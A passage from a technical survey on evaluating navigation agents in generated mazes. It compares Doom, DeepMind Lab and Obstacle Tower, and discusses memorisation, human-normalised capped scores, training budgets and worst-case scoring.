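| The task | Gato's apple level before the extra training | The controls and the look of the game |
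| The game | ASKA for SIMA 2, or Doom for Game-TARS | Similar games, and guides or videos on the web |
| The rules | MultiNet's switches | The look of the grid, and habits from similar environments |

A newly generated layout protects against memorised answers. If the generator produces a maze after a model's training data were collected, the data can't contain that maze's solution except by coincidence, which matters only for very small mazes.

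Generated mazes can stop being unseen once they are public. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes a test of 1,050 2D mazes, from 3 to 30 open cells wide, generated from fixed seeds so that other researchers can reproduce them. A model trained later could learn from the published mazes and their solutions. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the generator but drawing new seeds for each model, although comparing models on the same mazes then requires retesting the earlier ones.

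A model can be familiar with a maze generator even when the seeds are new. The mazes in *Lost in Aggregation* come from two well-known algorithms, depth-first search and Prim's, and the start and goal are always in opposite corners. A model that has learned to head for the opposite corner will have the right general direction for every seed. Potapov's design goes further by reserving a private group of mazes with items and types of square that researchers haven't seen. In some of them, the agent may also have to discover the rules.

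Whether familiarity is a problem depends on what the researchers want to claim. A household robot should know that fridges are usually in kitchens, and its owner won't care whether it learned this from generated houses or the web. But to claim that an agent can figure out how an unfamiliar environment works, researchers need to test it with new rules, since Astra solved 11 of 15 mazes with familiar objects but none of the 35 with switches.

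Researchers can also check for memorised answers by testing a model on both published mazes and new ones from the same generator with the same settings. If it does clearly better on the published mazes, it has probably trained on them. Similar scores are evidence against memorisation, but the model could still be relying on patterns that all the generator's mazes share.

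## Comparing agents across Doom, DeepMind Lab and Obstacle Tower

Suppose one agent escapes from 80% of new Doom mazes, another scores 73 on DMLab-30 and a third climbs 19 floors of Obstacle Tower. Nobody can tell from these numbers which agent is best at finding its way, because the platforms differ in almost everything that affects a score. Doom has no standard set of mazes, so the table uses Labyrinth as its example:

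| | Doom (Labyrinth) | DeepMind Lab (DMLab-30) | Obstacle Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The walls | Depends on the task, from the whole maze to little more than the starting point | Floor plan, rooms, lighting and visual theme |
| Training and test | 256 mazes for training, 64 held out | Separate test versions for 2 of the 30 tasks | 100 towers for training, 5 held out |
| Score | Success rate | Return in each task, rescaled and averaged | Floors completed |
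| Time limit | 2,100 steps | Set for each level, such as three minutes in the 2016 random maze | A timer that finished floors and blue orbs extend |
| Human reference | 20 players, in Arnold's deathmatches rather than in mazes | A human score for each task | 15 volunteers, who averaged 15.6 floors in new towers |
| Training budget | 200 million observations | From 100 million to 10 billion frames | 20 million steps at first, up to 10 billion in the contest |

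The platform's name alone does not identify the test. Juliani and colleagues wrote in 2019 that ViZDoom randomises only enemies and items and keeps its maps fixed. That is true of the scenarios in the original ViZDoom paper, but not of Labyrinth or MazeExplorer, which also run on ViZDoom.

Even the training budgets use different units. In Obstacle Tower, the agent makes one decision every five simulation steps, and the budget of 20 million steps counts decisions. For DeepMind Lab, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports frames, and its agents make one decision every four frames. Its 100 million frames therefore contain 25 million decisions, close to the 20 million in Obstacle Tower, although the published figures differ by a factor of five.

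### Ten percentage points or five floors

Suppose an agent clears each floor of a tower with probability q, independently of the other floors, and the tower has no top. It completes at least one floor with probability q, at least two with probability q², and so on. The expected number of floors is therefore

q + q² + q³ + … = q / (1 − q).

An agent whose probability q of clearing each floor is 0.8 averages 4 floors, and one with q = 0.9 averages 9. If each floor were a separate maze, the same improvement would raise the success rate from 80% to 90%. As q approaches 1, small differences in q produce large differences in the number of floors cleared. By the same calculation, the 19.4 floors of Alex Nichol's winning agent correspond to a q of 0.951, and the runner-up's 16.0 floors to 0.941.

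In the real tower, higher floors are harder and unused time carries over, so a slow agent may run out of time several floors after a delay. The score can also be insensitive to skill. An agent that can't open locked doors completes at most five floors, and raising its per-floor success rate q from 0.9 to 0.99 on those floors increases its average only from 3.7 to 4.9 floors.

Returns in DeepMind Lab's goal-finding mazes depend more on speed than success rates do. Suppose one agent always needs 60 seconds to reach the goal in a maze and another always needs 30. With a two-minute limit, both have a success rate of 100%. If each agent restarts after every success and earns 10 points per goal, the slower one has a return of 20 and the faster one 40. SPL would not make the scores comparable either, because it depends on route length.

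### Scores relative to a human

DMLab-30 needs a common scale even within one platform, because a return of 50 is excellent in some of its tasks and poor in others. Espeholt and colleagues rescale each task by

human-normalised score = 100 × (s − r) / (h − r),

where s is the agent's return, r is the return of an agent that acts at random and h is a human's. In one of the smaller goal-finding mazes, random play earns 7.7 and a human 267.5. Their single network for all 30 tasks earned 252.5, which gives it a score of 94. In a task where the agent has to pick out a described object, the same network earned 593.1 and the human 389.5, for a score of 152.

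The capped mean counts every score above 100 as exactly 100 and then averages over the tasks:

capped mean = (1/N) × Σ min[100, 100 × (sᵢ − rᵢ) / (hᵢ − rᵢ)]

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the cap prevents an agent from earning a very high average by exploiting superhuman reaction times in a few tasks. Scores have no lower limit, so an agent that does worse than random play in a task gets a negative score for it.

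The cap can reverse a ranking, and so can the choice of human. In this invented example, random play earns 0 in both tasks and the human reference for the maze is 100 points. In laser tag, a casual player earns 10 points and an expert 40:

| Agent | Maze | Laser tag | Mean (casual player) | Capped mean (casual player) | Capped mean (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 points | 30 points | 180 | 80 | 67.5 |
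| B | 90 points | 10 points | 95 | 95 | 57.5 |

Agent A has the higher uncapped mean because it scores 300 in laser tag. Capping that score at 100 puts B ahead. If the designers had recruited the expert instead, A would score 75 in laser tag and B would score 25, and A would lead again.

Capping scores can also change the ranking of real agents. Hafner and colleagues list results for IMPALA and for R2D2+, an agent that learns from a store of past experience, after 10 billion frames each. R2D2+ has the higher capped mean, at 85.4 to 85.1. Without the cap, the means calculated from Espeholt and colleagues' reference scores are about 113 for R2D2+ and 119 for IMPALA. R2D2+ leads on the capped mean only because of one task, laser tag against one opponent in a small arena, where it earned 31.8 points and IMPALA earned 0. Without that task, IMPALA would lead by 88 to 85, even with the cap.

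The choice of human reference can change a score enormously. Hafner and colleagues compare their agent, Dreamer, with an ordinary gamer and with the human world record on 57 Atari games. Its average score is 3,381 relative to the gamer and 74 relative to the record. About a third of the 3,381 comes from one game, Video Pinball, where the gamer scored only slightly more than random play, so the denominator h − r is tiny and Dreamer's normalized score is about 65,500.

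Obstacle Tower has no official human-normalised score, and any such score would depend on which players set the human baseline. If random play finishes almost no floors, Nichol's agent would score about 105 in the first round relative to Unity's volunteers, who had no particular background in similar games. In the final round, it would score about 39 relative to the experts who averaged around 50 floors. A score of 100 relative to the volunteers would represent a different level of skill from a score of 100 on DMLab-30, so putting both platforms on a human scale would not make them comparable.

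### How long the agents trained

Dreamer learns to predict what its actions will lead to, then practises on those predictions as well as in the environment. The DeepMind Lab results that Hafner and colleagues report for it and for other agents come from very different amounts of training:

| Agent | Frames | Capped mean on DMLab-30 |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 100 million | 31.0 |
| PPO | 100 million | 35.9 |
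| Dreamer | 100 million | 71.4 |
| IMPALA | 1 billion | 66.3 |
| IMPALA | 10 billion | 85.1 |
| R2D2+ | 10 billion | 85.4 |

With equal data, Dreamer leads IMPALA by 40 points. It leads by 5 points when IMPALA has ten times as much data and trails by 14 when IMPALA has a hundred times as much. Hafner and colleagues based their main claim on the middle comparison because 10 billion frames was too many for them to run and the older agents do badly with 100 million. These results are strong evidence that Dreamer learns from less experience, but they do not show which agent would be better if both trained until they stopped improving.

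Early scores on single tasks can be misleading. In the task with the described object, IMPALA earned 0.2 points after 100 million frames and 618.4 after a billion. In a visual search task, it scored 0 after a billion frames and 80.0 after 10 billion, slightly above the human score of 78.5. PPO earned 76.6 in that task after only 100 million frames. More training didn't always help, though. When IMPALA had to choose an object that didn't match another, its return fell from 63.2 to 39.0 between 1 billion and 10 billion frames.

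Frame counts also measure experience rather than computation. Dreamer's network has about 200 million parameters, compared with 1.6 million in the larger network of Espeholt and colleagues, and it trains on each collected step about 32 times on average. A limit on frames makes sense for a robot, which gathers experience slowly, but a limit on days of computing may be fairer for someone with a fast simulator and one graphics card.

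It also matters whether the tasks share a training budget. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* describes a version of IMPALA that keeps tasks with large rewards from dominating learning. One network trained on all 30 tasks for 10 billion frames, about 333 million per task, and scored 72.8. Dreamer scored a similar 71.4, but with a separate agent for each task, each trained on 100 million frames. The PopArt network used more data, but learning every task with one set of weights is harder.

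The same paper shows that an agent's controls can matter as much as its algorithm. With the nine actions in Espeholt and colleagues' experiments, an agent couldn't look up or down, and some tasks were impossible. With 15 actions, which added finer turns and the ability to look up and down, ordinary IMPALA scored 58.4, compared with its original best of 49.4. In Obstacle Tower, by contrast, Booth's agent improved when it had fewer actions. A comparison between algorithms therefore needs the same controls for each, and the best controls for one platform may be a poor choice for another.

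### Whether rankings carry over

The differences between these platforms would matter little to someone choosing an algorithm if the same algorithms performed best on all of them. Training the same agents on at least two of the three platforms would test this directly. Kempka and colleagues, Espeholt and colleagues, and Juliani and colleagues each used only one, so their results can't show whether the rankings change between platforms, and the indirect evidence is limited.

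Variants of PPO took the top places in the Obstacle Tower contest, and a modified IMPALA came fifth. PPO also has a small lead over IMPALA on DMLab-30 after 100 million frames. But the contest entrants added recordings of human play, extra rewards and other aids, so their ranking may have had little to do with the basic algorithms.

Minecraft allows a cleaner comparison, although it is not one of the three platforms. Its world is also 3D, and the game generates a new one for every episode. Hafner and colleagues gave agents about one point for each of 12 steps towards finding a diamond, such as making a wooden pickaxe. After 100 million steps, the results were:

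| Agent | Minecraft return | DMLab-30 capped mean |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 9.1 | 71.4 |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | 31.0 |
| PPO | 5.1 | 35.9 |

Dreamer leads on both Minecraft and DeepMind Lab, but IMPALA and PPO swap places. Hafner and colleagues tuned IMPALA for Minecraft themselves, whereas its DeepMind Lab results come from another group's runs, which were not designed for learning from little data. The swap may therefore come from the tuning rather than the environments.

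An agent's clear lead in one kind of maze can also disappear in another. Dreamer beat PPO in all eight of DMLab-30's "explore" tasks, usually by a factor of two or more. In the maze game of ProcGen, a suite of 2D games with generated levels, PPO scored 7.9 and Dreamer 6.9. The agent sees the ProcGen maze from above, so it has less to remember and less to infer from each image. Each ProcGen result comes from a single training run, so luck could explain the difference.

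Agent rankings can change even within one platform. In Obstacle Tower, PPO overtook Rainbow after adaptation and longer training. Readers therefore have little reason to expect a ranking to hold on another platform unless it has been tested there.

### Choosing what to compare

Since no single number works for all three platforms, researchers have to decide what they want to know before choosing a measure:

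| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Result for each task | Where does this agent succeed, and where does it fail? |
| Ranks, or number of tasks won | Which agent is usually better, by however little? |
| Capped mean | How close is the agent to the chosen humans across the whole suite? |
| Generalisation gap | How much does its score depend on having seen the layouts before? |
| Worst score over layouts | How badly can it do in one of the places tested? |

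Reporting results for each task preserves the most information. It would show that IMPALA and R2D2+ both earned nothing in laser tag against one opponent in a large arena, which can't be seen from an average of 85. Thirty numbers are hard to compare at a glance, but a paper can report any average alongside them.

Ranks don't need a human reference. After 10 billion frames, IMPALA beats R2D2+ in 22 tasks, loses in 7 and ties in one, even though its capped mean is lower. But ranks treat all wins alike, so IMPALA's 80.0 to 79.9 win in visual search counts as much as R2D2+'s 31.8 to 0 win in laser tag. The interquartile mean better reflects the size of the differences.

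A generalisation gap is measured in the same units as the score. Labyrinth's gap was about five percentage points, while Rainbow, after training on 100 towers, cleared 1.4 fewer floors in new ones, falling from 4.8 to 3.4. If every floor before the locked doors is equally hard, its chance of clearing a floor fell from about 99% to 87%. This expresses both gaps in percentage terms, but a floor and a maze are still different tasks.

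Only two DMLab-30 tasks have separate test versions, so the suite as a whole has no comparable gap between training and test scores. The PopArt agent averaged 73.5 in training and 72.8 in the test. If the whole difference came from those two tasks, it would be about 10 points on each.

Counting successes by training run or by episode can also give opposite impressions. All of Dreamer's Minecraft runs found a diamond at some point in training, but by the end Dreamer found one in only 0.4% of episodes. The 100% success rate across runs is evidence that the method can discover the whole sequence of steps, while the per-episode rate measures how often the trained agent completes it.

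### The worst layout

In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) score each agent by its lowest result over 5 to 50 environment seeds, because an average can hide a layout in which the agent does very badly. Their 14 simulated games include chasing, hiding and finding a way around obstacles. In their main method, a language model drafts a short program to control the character, and an exhaustive search fills in the missing parts. The programs use distance measurements instead of images as input.

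Gumin and colleagues wanted to stop one lucky layout from inflating a score. The minimum also saves time, because the search can discard a program as soon as it does worse in one layout than the best program so far did in any. On average, the search needed only 1.07 test episodes per program. They compared the resulting programs with agents trained by PPO:

| Game | PPO, average | PPO, worst | Program, worst |
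|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding cats | 3,031 | 595 | 1,572 |
| Finding a way to targets | 7.6 | 2 | 8 |
| Chasing a target | 62 | 35 | 8 |

In the pathfinding game, the program's worst result is better than PPO's average, so the program wins on both worst-case and average results. With the cats, the program wins in the worst case, but PPO's average is so far above both minimums that PPO might have won if Gumin and colleagues had compared averages. Comparing worst cases also somewhat favours the programs, because the search selected them by their worst score, while PPO is trained to increase its average return.

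A single maze with no way out would give every agent a minimum score of zero, so Gumin and colleagues designed their generators to avoid impossible levels. The minimum also tends to fall as the number of layouts grows. An agent that escapes from 99% of mazes has a 53% chance of escaping from all 64 in a test set, but almost no chance of escaping from all 640 in a larger one. Researchers who compare worst cases therefore need to test every agent on the same number of layouts, and preferably on the same layouts.

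Obstacle Tower would be especially sensitive to this. In the tower with no top, the lowest of n independent attempts averages qⁿ / (1 − qⁿ) floors. For an agent with q = 0.9, which averages 9 floors, that comes to 1.4 floors over five attempts and less than 0.1 over 25. Every floor in this example is equally hard, so those low scores would come from bad luck rather than harder towers. To find the towers that are hardest for an agent, researchers would have to average many attempts in each tower and then take the lowest average.
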